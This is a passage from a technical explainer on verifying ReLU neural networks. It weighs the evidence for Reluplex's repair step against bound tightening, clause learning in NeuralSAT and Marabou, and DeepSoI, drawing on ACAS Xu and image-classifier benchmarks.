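xᵇ ≥ 0    or   xᶠ = 0
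xᶠ = xᵇ   or   xᵇ ≤ 0
xᶠ = xᵇ   or   xᶠ = 0
```

The first clause is true of every number, so it excludes nothing. The second covers negative values of xᵇ, and the third positive ones. The fourth is needed for xᵇ = 0, where only it excludes pairs such as (0, 1.5). The splitting rule in the 2017 paper corresponds to the first clause only.

The lemma is the same disjunction as in the ordinary encoding, but the SAT solver receives it only for a ReLU that repair has failed to fix. The theory solver handles all other ReLUs alone, as atoms.

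Barrett and colleagues also explain that a lemma is unnecessary if the current constraints rule out all cases but one, because the theory solver can continue with the remaining case. For a ReLU, this happens when tighter bounds fix the phase. If the constraints rule out every case, the lemma is false as soon as the SAT solver receives it, and the SAT solver backtracks. The SAT solver has to choose a case only if at least two are open.

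### When the scheme terminates

A lemma may contain atoms that do not occur in the original formula, so a theory solver might keep producing new atoms forever. Barrett and colleagues therefore require that, for each input, a finite set contains every literal on which the theory solver could request a split, including requests that arise from earlier splits. The set must exist, but no one needs to compute it.

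ReLUs meet this condition. The lemma for one pair uses four atoms and splitting never creates new pairs, so an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs needs at most 1,200 atoms.

The finite set alone is not sufficient. The theory solver must also return an answer or a lemma after finitely many steps, which is why Reluplex needs its splitting threshold. Once the SAT solver has made all the requested splits, the theory solver must be able to recognise every contradiction. The 2017 rule does not meet this requirement. Finally, the SAT solver must not learn and forget clauses forever without doing anything else. If it restarts repeatedly, the intervals between restarts must grow, unless it keeps learning clauses that it never forgets.

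Solvers for integer problems split in a similar way. Simplex may find x = 2.5 for a variable that has to be an integer, and the solver then considers two cases:

```
x ≤ 2   or   x ≥ 3
```

As with ReLUs, the solver first ignores the difficult constraint and splits only if the solution to the linear problem violates it. Both cases rule out the current value of x, just as both cases of the corrected ReLU split rule out an inconsistent pair.

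One split settles a ReLU for the rest of the branch, but an integer variable may need to be split repeatedly, at 1.5, then at 0.5, and so on. For example, the equation 2x − 2y = 1 has no integer solution because the left-hand side is always even. If x and y have no bounds, however, some branch always has a fractional solution, so the splitting never ends. The atoms x ≤ 2, x ≤ 1, x ≤ 0 and so on form an infinite set, so the finiteness condition fails. Dutertre and de Moura combine this kind of branching with cutting planes, extra inequalities that remove fractional solutions but no integer ones. They found that the cuts dramatically speed up the search in several cases.

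### The program behind the 2017 results

Katz and colleagues' prototype contains three parts:

- The simplex engine stores the tableau and performs pivots and updates. It is a modified version of GLPK, an open-source solver for linear problems. One of the changes lets the rest of the program tighten bounds with the rows that GLPK computes.
- The Reluplex engine directs the search, repairs ReLU pairs and tightens bounds.
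- A small SMT core manages the case splits that the Reluplex engine requests.

The prototype has no full SAT solver. Its queries are lists of constraints that must all hold, so the core only has to track the splits and undo them. It can undo several splits at once after a contradiction, but Katz and colleagues do not mention storing the reason for the contradiction as a clause. They point out that DPLL(T) and splitting on demand would extend the method to formulas with arbitrary logical structure.

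Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023) argue in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that by relying so heavily on splitting on demand, Reluplex gave up clause learning, theory propagation and restarts, which make SMT solvers fast on large problems. This objection applies more to Reluplex's implementation than to splitting on demand itself. Barrett and colleagues wanted to pass splits to a SAT solver because it handles disjunctions well, and the solver can learn from those splits. Reluplex also has a form of theory propagation, since its bound tightening can fix a ReLU's phase without a split.

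### Learning a clause from the small network

The unsolvable query on the small network, with x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₄ between 1.5 and 2, shows what a SAT solver could learn. The variable r₂ is true if neuron 2 is active and false if inactive, and r₃ is defined the same way for neuron 3.

Suppose the SAT solver makes r₂ false and r₃ true. The second choice adds the equation a₅ = x₃ᶠ − x₃ᵇ, with a₅ fixed at 0. The certificate given earlier for this combination corresponds to the row

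```
x₄ = x₂ᶠ − x₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₅
```

This row limits x₄ to 1, which is too small. The explanation contains six bounds:

| Bound | Origin |
|---|---|
| x₄ ≥ 1.5 | query |
| x₁ ≥ −1 | query |
| a₂ ≤ 0 and a₃ ≤ 0 | network equations |
| x₂ᶠ ≤ 0 | neuron 2 inactive |
| a₅ ≤ 0 | neuron 3 active |

Only the last two depend on choices of the SAT solver, so at least one of those choices must be wrong. The learned clause is

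```
r₂   or   not r₃
```

In words, neuron 2 is active or neuron 3 is inactive. If the SAT solver later makes neuron 3 active, unit propagation makes neuron 2 active without running simplex. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* proves more generally that whenever a certificate shows that the constraints of certain phases contradict each other, the clause that negates those phases is valid.

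The clause saves no work in this query because the search reaches that combination only once. The other three combinations produce the clauses "not r₂ or not r₃", "not r₂ or r₃" and "r₂ or r₃". No choice of r₂ and r₃ satisfies all four clauses, so the answer is UNSAT, but simplex had to refute all four combinations to reach it.

In a larger network, the solver might split ten other ReLUs before it reaches these two neurons. The same pair of phases could then occur in as many as 1,024 branches. If the contradiction depends on only those two phases, one learned clause excludes the pair from all of them. When the solver undoes several splits at once, it uses an explanation only for that backtracking step, whereas a learned clause remains available for the rest of the search.

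### Giving the SAT solver more of the work

Duong and colleagues built NeuralSAT to use such clauses. It gives every ReLU a true-or-false variable from the start, and a DPLL search assigns the values. The theory solver checks the linear constraints of the phases chosen so far instead of repairing ReLU pairs. It then estimates the range of every neuron with fast approximations that never exclude a possible value. If a range fixes the phase of another ReLU, the theory solver passes that phase back to the SAT solver.

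In their example, the inputs are p in [−1, 1] and q in [−2, 2], and the network is

```
gᵇ = −0.5p + 0.5q + 1
hᵇ = p + q − 1
y  = −gᶠ + hᶠ − 1
```

NeuralSAT has to show that y never exceeds 0, so it searches for an input with y > 0. The first estimate, y ≤ 1, does not rule this out. The SAT solver then tries making h inactive, which lowers the limit to y ≤ −1 and contradicts y > 0, so it learns that h must be active. With this constraint, gᵇ is at least 0.5, so the theory solver derives that g is active too. Both neurons are now linear, and y = 1.5p + 0.5q − 3 is at most −0.5, which again contradicts y > 0. This second contradiction does not depend on any choice, so the answer is UNSAT after a single decision.

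The solver also restarts when a run has processed too many combinations (300, for example) or taken too long. It then tries the ReLUs in a different order but keeps all the learned clauses, because they follow from the query regardless of the search order. On one difficult benchmark, NeuralSAT solved 53% more problems with both clause learning and restarts than with neither. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, which finished fourth of 13 tools, as still following this design.

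*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) shows that a learned clause also remains valid for later queries on the same network if their input and output ranges lie within the original ones. For example, the clause from the small network still holds if the output must lie between 1.6 and 2. It does not hold for outputs between 0.5 and 1, because the input −0.7 makes neuron 2 inactive and neuron 3 active and gives an output of 0.7.

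Elsaleh and colleagues added this method to Marabou. Marabou still chooses the splits, but at each node of the search tree it passes the current phases to CaDiCaL, a SAT solver that holds the clauses from earlier queries. If CaDiCaL finds a contradiction, the branch ends. Otherwise, it may derive further phases that must hold.

The method was first used to find how far an image's pixels can change before the network's classification changes. This requires a series of queries with different limits on the change, and each query can reuse clauses from queries with larger limits. With this reuse, the average time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, and the number of images solved within the time limit rose from 160 to 185 out of 1,000.

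The gain was larger for queries generated while training a safety certificate for a spacecraft docking controller. When one of these queries took too long, the solver split its input range in half and reused the clauses in both halves. The average time for the 491 queries that needed splitting fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds. The inherited clauses ended a branch or fixed a phase only 1.7 times per query on average, so even a few such deductions can save a lot of work if they come early in the search.

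## What the experiments show about repair

Repairs cannot make an answer wrong, so the open question is whether they save time. Katz and colleagues tested their whole solver on the ACAS Xu networks in 2017, but they reported no run with repair switched off and no table of results for different splitting thresholds. Later experiments by other teams come closer to isolating the effect of repair.

### The ACAS Xu networks

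ACAS Xu advises an unmanned aircraft whether to turn when another aircraft is nearby. An earlier design stored the advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which its developers worried was too large for certified avionics hardware. An array of 45 small networks takes up less than 3 MB. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values).

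Each network's five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to either side, and the lowest score determines the advice. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total. In 2017 that was about ten times the size of the largest networks anyone had verified.

### Eight satisfiable queries

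Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with four SMT solvers and with Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and mixed-integer problems. They picked two of the networks and wrote eight simple queries, each testing whether one output can reach a given value. All eight have solutions. Every solver had four hours per query, and the table gives the times in seconds.

| Solver | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
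|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 93 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Gurobi | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Yices | 1 | 37 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| MathSat | 2,040 | 9,780 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Z3 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| CVC4 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Reluplex solved all eight test properties in a little over two minutes altogether, but repair was not the only difference between it and the other solvers. The SMT solvers used exact arithmetic, which is much slower, and had no built-in support for ReLUs. Katz and colleagues attribute the SMT solvers' poor results to both. Reluplex's ReLU support included bound tightening as well as repair.

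Like Reluplex, Gurobi uses floating-point arithmetic, so the comparison with it is more informative. Gurobi solved three of the eight queries, each faster than Reluplex did. Its logs showed that it finished quickly whenever it didn't have to split and timed out whenever it did. Reluplex solved the other five queries in 4 to 93 seconds, which looks like a good result for repair.

The encoding handicapped Gurobi, however. Katz and colleagues gave each ReLU two 0-or-1 variables and linked them to xᵇ and xᶠ through a very large constant M. Before it splits, a mixed-integer solver lets such variables take fractional values. With both at ½, the constraints on the pair become

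```
−M/2 ≤ xᵇ − xᶠ ≤ M/2      xᵇ ≤ M/2      0 ≤ xᶠ ≤ M/2
```

and for a huge M these exclude almost nothing. Unless Gurobi tightened M by itself, it had to split a ReLU to learn anything about it. A better encoding replaces M with the actual bounds of each neuron.

### Ten properties

The main test covered ten safety properties, some of them on nearly all the networks. The depth is each network's largest number of nested splits, averaged over the networks in that row.

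| | Property | Networks and result | Time (s) | Depth | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 41 UNSAT, 4 timeouts | 394,517 | 47 | 1,522,384 |
| 2 | same situation: "clear of conflict" never scores worst | 1 UNSAT | 463 | 55 | 88,388 |
| | | 35 SAT | 82,419 | 44 | 284,515 |
| 3 | intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 UNSAT | 28,156 | 22 | 52,080 |
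| 4 | intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 UNSAT | 12,475 | 21 | 23,940 |
| 5 | intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 UNSAT | 19,355 | 46 | 58,914 |
| 6 | intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 UNSAT | 180,288 | 50 | 548,496 |
| 7 | large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 timeout | – | – | – |
| 8 | large vertical separation after weak left: weak left or "clear of conflict" | 1 SAT | 40,102 | 69 | 116,697 |
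| 9 | intruder nearby after weak right: strong left | 1 UNSAT | 99,634 | 48 | 227,002 |
| 10 | distant intruder: "clear of conflict" | 1 UNSAT | 19,944 | 49 | 88,520 |

The completed runs took about ten days of computing and three million splits. The solver never finished property 7, which covers the full range of distances, angles and speeds. The 35 violations of property 2 were acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. The violation of property 8 was a real fault that confirmed a discrepancy with the lookup table already seen in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

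Katz and colleagues report that splits were nested 21 to 69 deep in networks with 300 ReLUs. They conclude from these depths that the solver never had to split many of the ReLUs, and from the split counts that it skipped large parts of the search space. The results support both conclusions. For property 1, the solver made about 37,000 splits per network, while a complete tree of depth 47 has more than 10¹⁴ leaves.

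But repair can hardly explain this, at least in the UNSAT rows, because a repair adds no constraint. If the solver refuted a leaf without splitting some ReLU, then either bound tightening had fixed that ReLU or the contradiction didn't depend on it. Katz and colleagues call bound tightening "extremely useful" and report that after the solver had split about 10% of the ReLUs, tightening often fixed all the rest. Repair could have helped only indirectly, by influencing which ReLUs the solver split and which tableau rows it used for tightening.

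In the SAT rows, repair alone could have found a solution, but it mostly did not. Property 2 fails only if "clear of conflict" scores at least as high as every other output, so one query per network is enough. Over the 35 networks with a counterexample, the solver averaged about 8,100 splits and 39 minutes per network, though a few hard networks may dominate the average. Property 8 took 116,697 splits, but it can fail in three ways, and the solver may have used some of those splits to rule out a way that was impossible.

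The eight simpler queries give a better impression. In almost all rows of the large table, the solver made between two and five splits per second. If it worked at a similar pace on the simple queries, it made at most a few dozen splits in each of the seven that took under ten seconds. Repair probably contributed there, although tightening may have done much of the work. (The single UNSAT network for property 2 doesn't fit this pattern, with 88,388 splits in 463 seconds, or 191 per second. Katz and colleagues don't comment on it, and one of the two figures may be a misprint.)

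The robustness tests, which check whether the advice can change within a distance δ of a chosen input, leave the same ambiguity. For one point, the solver took 24 to 239 seconds to find a counterexample at the three larger values of δ, but 609 seconds to return UNSAT at δ = 0.025. For another point, every answer was UNSAT, and the time rose from 6 seconds at δ = 0.01 to 14,560 seconds at δ = 0.1. Any solver that stops at its first counterexample tends to be faster on satisfiable queries, with or without repair.

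### Repair inside branch and bound

*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* gives the clearest account of what repair can and cannot do, and describes Reluplex as a form of branch and bound. The paper turns a property into a minimisation problem by adding a final layer to the network. The property holds if that layer's minimum output is positive, and any input with a negative output is a counterexample.

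The small network has two hidden neurons and an input between −1 and 1, and the claim is that its output x₄ stays below 0.5. A solver can check this claim by minimising 0.5 − x₄. The input 0.7 gives −0.2, so the minimum is negative and the claim is false. The value at any input is an upper bound on the minimum. Proving a true claim requires a positive lower bound, which no number of tested inputs can supply.

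Each part of Reluplex then has a counterpart in the general method:

| Branch and bound | Reluplex |
|---|---|
| lower bound: show that a part of the search space contains no counterexample | simplex finds the linear part unsolvable |
| upper bound: find a counterexample | repair |
| branching: divide the problem | split a ReLU |
| choice of branch | prefer the ReLU with the most repairs |

On this reading, repair can help Reluplex reach a SAT answer sooner. On an UNSAT query there is no satisfying assignment to find, so each repair wastes time unless it improves the choice of splits or leads to tighter bounds.

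Bunel and his co-authors also compared the solvers on 188 ACAS Xu properties, using one processor core and a limit of two hours per property. Reluplex solved 79.26%, the most of any existing method. Their own best method solved 98.40% within one hour and reached Reluplex's success rate about a hundred times faster.

The winning method has no repair step and looks for counterexamples by testing random inputs. It divides the range of an input instead of splitting ReLUs, and recalculates the bounds of the whole network for each smaller range. It takes 1.81 seconds per subproblem on average, compared with 0.30 for Reluplex, but its better bounds leave far fewer subproblems to examine. So on these networks, good bounds helped much more than Reluplex's way of searching for counterexamples. The test doesn't show whether repair helped or hurt Reluplex, since nobody ran Reluplex without it.

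Reluplex solved more of the ACAS Xu properties than another solver, Planet, even though Planet needed only 0.0015 seconds per subproblem. Planet splits ReLUs as Reluplex does, uses the same library for linear problems and also analyses conflicts, but it has no search for counterexamples and no rule for choosing the next ReLU. Repair may be part of the reason for Reluplex's lead, but the two solvers also differ in how they bound the network. Reluplex tightens its bounds as it goes, while Planet kept its initial approximation throughout the search. Bunel and his co-authors built a solver with the same splits and the same kind of approximation as Planet, but refreshed the approximation after every split, and it did much better than Planet. Tightening the bounds during the search could therefore explain Reluplex's lead without any contribution from repair.

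### Does repair pick the right splits?

The best argument for repair on UNSAT queries is that it shows which ReLU pairs to split. Katz and colleagues expected their counter to limit splits to the pairs that are hard to repair, which would keep the search tree small.

The choice of splits matters. On a subset of 20 ACAS Xu properties, Bunel and his co-authors compared two versions of their method that differed only in how they chose which input range to divide. The version that estimated the effect of every possible division and chose the most promising one needed about a tenth as many subproblems as the version that always divided the widest range.

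That makes it plausible that a good signal from repair could make up for many failed repairs, but it doesn't show that the repair counter is a good signal. A high count can come from an unlucky series of pivots, and neither paper compares the counter with another way of ordering the ReLUs, even a random one. The depths in the ACAS Xu table would look much the same if bound tightening alone were responsible for them.

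### Repair in Marabou

Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex. It kept the loop of running simplex, repairing violated constraints, and splitting into cases after too many repairs, but it made the repair step general. Each type of constraint has to supply a test of whether the current values satisfy it, a list of possible repairs, a list of cases for splitting, and rules for tightening bounds. The rest of the solver doesn't depend on which function the constraint represents.

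For a ReLU pair with the values (−5, 3), the possible repairs are to raise xᵇ to 3 or lower xᶠ to 0, as in Reluplex. The first version also supported the maximum function. Suppose y should equal max(x₁, x₂), but the values are x₁ = 2, x₂ = 5 and y = 3. The constraint becomes true if y rises to 5 or if x₂ falls to 3. If repairs keep failing, the solver splits the constraint into the cases

```
y = x₁ and x₁ ≥ x₂      or      y = x₂ and x₂ ≥ x₁
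```

The same scheme works for any function made of finitely many linear pieces, and version 2.0 supports more than ten types of non-linear constraint, some of them curved. Repair still had the same weakness, in that it changed one constraint at a time without accounting for the others, and simplex could undo the change in the next step.

### Minimising the total error

In their 2022 paper on the sum of infeasibilities, Wu and colleagues criticise this kind of repair because only a split can end the resulting cycle. Their method, DeepSoI, searches only among solutions to the linear constraints for one with no ReLU errors.

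It starts from a tighter set of linear constraints than Reluplex's linear part. If xᵇ lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, each ReLU pair must satisfy

```
xᶠ ≥ 0      xᶠ ≥ xᵇ      xᶠ ≤ u(xᵇ − l)/(u − l)
```

These three lines form the smallest triangle that contains the graph of the ReLU on that range. The third line alone settles the earlier query that made Reluplex cycle. On the small network with inputs from −1 to 1, it gives x₂ᶠ ≤ (x₁ + 1)/2 and x₃ᶠ ≤ (1 − x₁)/2. The right-hand sides add up to 1, so the output cannot reach 1.5, and the query is UNSAT before any repair or split.

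If the tighter linear problem has a solution, DeepSoI adds up the errors of all the ReLUs:

```
f = Σ min(xᶠ − xᵇ, xᶠ)
```

This sum is 0 exactly when every pair is consistent, so the query has a solution if and only if the smallest possible value of f is 0.

A linear solver cannot minimise f directly because each term contains a "min". Choosing one of the two expressions for each ReLU makes the sum a linear function. Wu and colleagues call such a set of choices a phase pattern. The small network has four phase patterns. The next table gives each pattern's sum and its smallest value for a query that asks for an output between 0.5 and 1, with the input between −1 and 1.

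| Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum of errors | Smallest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| active: x₂ᶠ − x₂ᵇ | active: x₃ᶠ − x₃ᵇ | x₄ | 0.5 |
| active: x₂ᶠ − x₂ᵇ | inactive: x₃ᶠ | x₄ − x₁ | 0 |
| inactive: x₂ᶠ | active: x₃ᶠ − x₃ᵇ | x₄ + x₁ | 0 |
| inactive: x₂ᶠ | inactive: x₃ᶠ | x₄ | 0.5 |

Suppose the linear solver first returns x₁ = 0, x₂ᶠ = 0.5 and x₃ᶠ = 0, with both xᵇ values at 0. Neuron 2 then has an error of 0.5. An xᵇ value of 0 counts as active, so DeepSoI starts with the first row and finds a minimum of 0.5. It then picks a ReLU at random and switches its expression. Either switch leads to a row with a minimum of 0, for example at x₁ = x₄ = 0.5, so DeepSoI returns SAT.

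With n ReLUs there can be 2ⁿ patterns, too many to try them all. DeepSoI moves between neighbouring patterns by a standard random method, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. If the current pattern has the minimum c and the proposed one c′, it accepts the proposal with probability

```
min(1, exp(−β(c′ − c)))
```

The solver always accepts a proposal that lowers the minimum and sometimes accepts one that raises it, which lets it escape dead ends. Wu and colleagues use β = 10, so a proposal that raises the minimum by 0.1 has about a 37% chance of being accepted. After a set number of rejections (two in their main experiments), the solver stops searching and splits a ReLU.

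If a solution exists, the probability that DeepSoI finds it approaches 1 as the search goes on, though Wu and colleagues can't say how long that will take. Repair offers no such guarantee. But DeepSoI would have to examine every pattern to prove UNSAT by this search alone, so, like repair, it needs case splits around it.

The search also supplies a score for choosing the splits. Whenever DeepSoI proposes to switch a ReLU, it measures how much the minimum changes, calls the size of this change Δ, and updates that ReLU's score:

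```
score := γ · score + (1 − γ) · Δ
```

With γ = 0.5, recent changes count most. The solver splits the ReLU with the highest score. Near the top of the tree, it has too little data to rely on scores, so it follows a fixed order. Unlike Reluplex's counter, this score measures how much a change affected all the ReLUs together.

### Tests with and without a search

Wu and colleagues tested the method on 990 queries about 11 image networks with 512 to 5,196 ReLUs, and allowed an hour of processor time per query. The networks classify digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR10) and traffic signs (GTSR), or estimate an aircraft's position on a taxiway (TaxiNet). The table gives the number of solved queries.

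| | Queries | Reluplex procedure | Splits only | DeepSoI, same splitting rule | DeepSoI, own splitting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 270 | 79 | 92 | 136 | 136 |
| TaxiNet | 270 | 53 | 127 | 237 | 248 |
| CIFAR10 | 270 | 39 | 65 | 161 | 166 |
| GTSR | 180 | 92 | 180 | 179 | 180 |
| All | 990 | 263 | 464 | 713 | 730 |

(The totals are sums of the results for the individual networks. Two of the paper's printed totals are lower by one or two.)

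The "splits only" solver checks the linear constraints and splits as soon as a ReLU is inconsistent. The solver in the next column uses the same linear solver, initial bounds and splitting rule, and differs only in running the DeepSoI search before each split. It solved over 50% more queries, which shows that trying to satisfy the ReLUs before splitting can be well worth the time. The Reluplex papers lack such a controlled comparison, and this one tests DeepSoI, whose search differs a lot from Reluplex's repairs.

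The Reluplex procedure, as implemented in Marabou, solved fewer queries overall than splitting alone, though it solved more on one CIFAR10 network (33 against 26). These two configurations differ in more than repair. All the runs except Reluplex used Gurobi for the linear problems. The Reluplex run probably used Marabou's own slower simplex engine, since repair needs direct access to the tableau, but Wu and colleagues don't say which solver it used or how it chose its splits. The results are good evidence that DeepSoI was the better procedure for Marabou, but only weak evidence about the effect of repair itself.

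DeepSoI's own splitting rule raised the total number of solved queries by only 17. It did better on TaxiNet and CIFAR10 but solved five fewer queries on one of the MNIST networks. So the search helped mainly within each subproblem, and only modestly by guiding where to split. If Reluplex's cruder counter also helps choose good splits, its effect is unlikely to be larger, although no experiment here measures it.

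Wu and colleagues also varied the number of rejected proposals DeepSoI allows before it stops searching, from one to six. They ran 360 queries with a fixed order of splits. The times and subproblem counts are averages over the UNSAT queries that every setting solved.

| Rejections allowed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT queries solved | 192 | 199 | 196 | 204 | 203 | 207 |
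| UNSAT queries solved | 91 | 90 | 90 | 89 | 90 | 89 |
| Time (s) | 97.75 | 129.0 | 83.6 | 108.1 | 137.0 | 187.8 |
| Subproblems | 12,948 | 12,712 | 6,122 | 5,586 | 6,404 | 8,948 |

This is the closest thing to the missing table of thresholds, though it counts rejections over all the ReLUs instead of repairs of one pair. More searching finds more counterexamples but doesn't prove more properties, as expected under the branch-and-bound reading. More surprisingly, the last row shows that UNSAT queries needed fewer than half as many subproblems with three or four rejections. Wu and colleagues believe that simplex derives extra bounds during the search and that the solver reuses them later. A failed search can therefore still help with a proof if the solver keeps those bounds. Past that point, extra searching only adds time.

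Searching also adds time on easy queries. ERAN, a verifier that relies on fast approximations of the network, solved more queries than DeepSoI when the time limit was below about 30 seconds, but fewer with longer limits. Wu and colleagues suggest that splitting immediately may be better on easier queries. When both solvers ran on two threads, DeepSoI's advantage came mostly from satisfiable queries.

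Some of those satisfiable queries were hard for a method that needs less computation. Wu and colleagues first ran AutoAttack, a leading program for finding small changes that make a network misclassify an image, on 40 images of digits for each of the three MNIST networks, 120 cases in all. Their solver then looked for a smaller change, with up to 30 minutes for each attempt. It succeeded in 53.3% of the cases, and the changes it found were on average 26.3% smaller than AutoAttack's.

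### What became of repair

By 2024 the Marabou team had made DeepSoI the default. Wu and colleagues report in their description of version 2.0 that DeepSoI "empirically consistently outperforms" the Reluplex procedure. Much of the tool's progress came from other changes, though. Recording case splits as changes to bounds, without adding equations, cut the simplex engine's running time by more than half. The solver also recalculates bounds for the whole network at every new subproblem.

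*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, a more recent paper whose authors include Katz and Barrett, outlines the general approach without mentioning repair. The solver it describes checks the linear part and splits a ReLU immediately if the solution violates one. It still tightens bounds to avoid splits. The outline is schematic, so the actual program may still search for repairs, but the omission suggests that readers can understand the approach without them.

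Marabou came second in the annual neural network verification competition in 2023, with the best score of any tool that ran without a graphics processor. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven tools, and Marabou is not one of them. It is also not among the 13 tools that Ladner and colleagues rank for 2026, when the best tools combined branch and bound with fast bound calculations on graphics processors.
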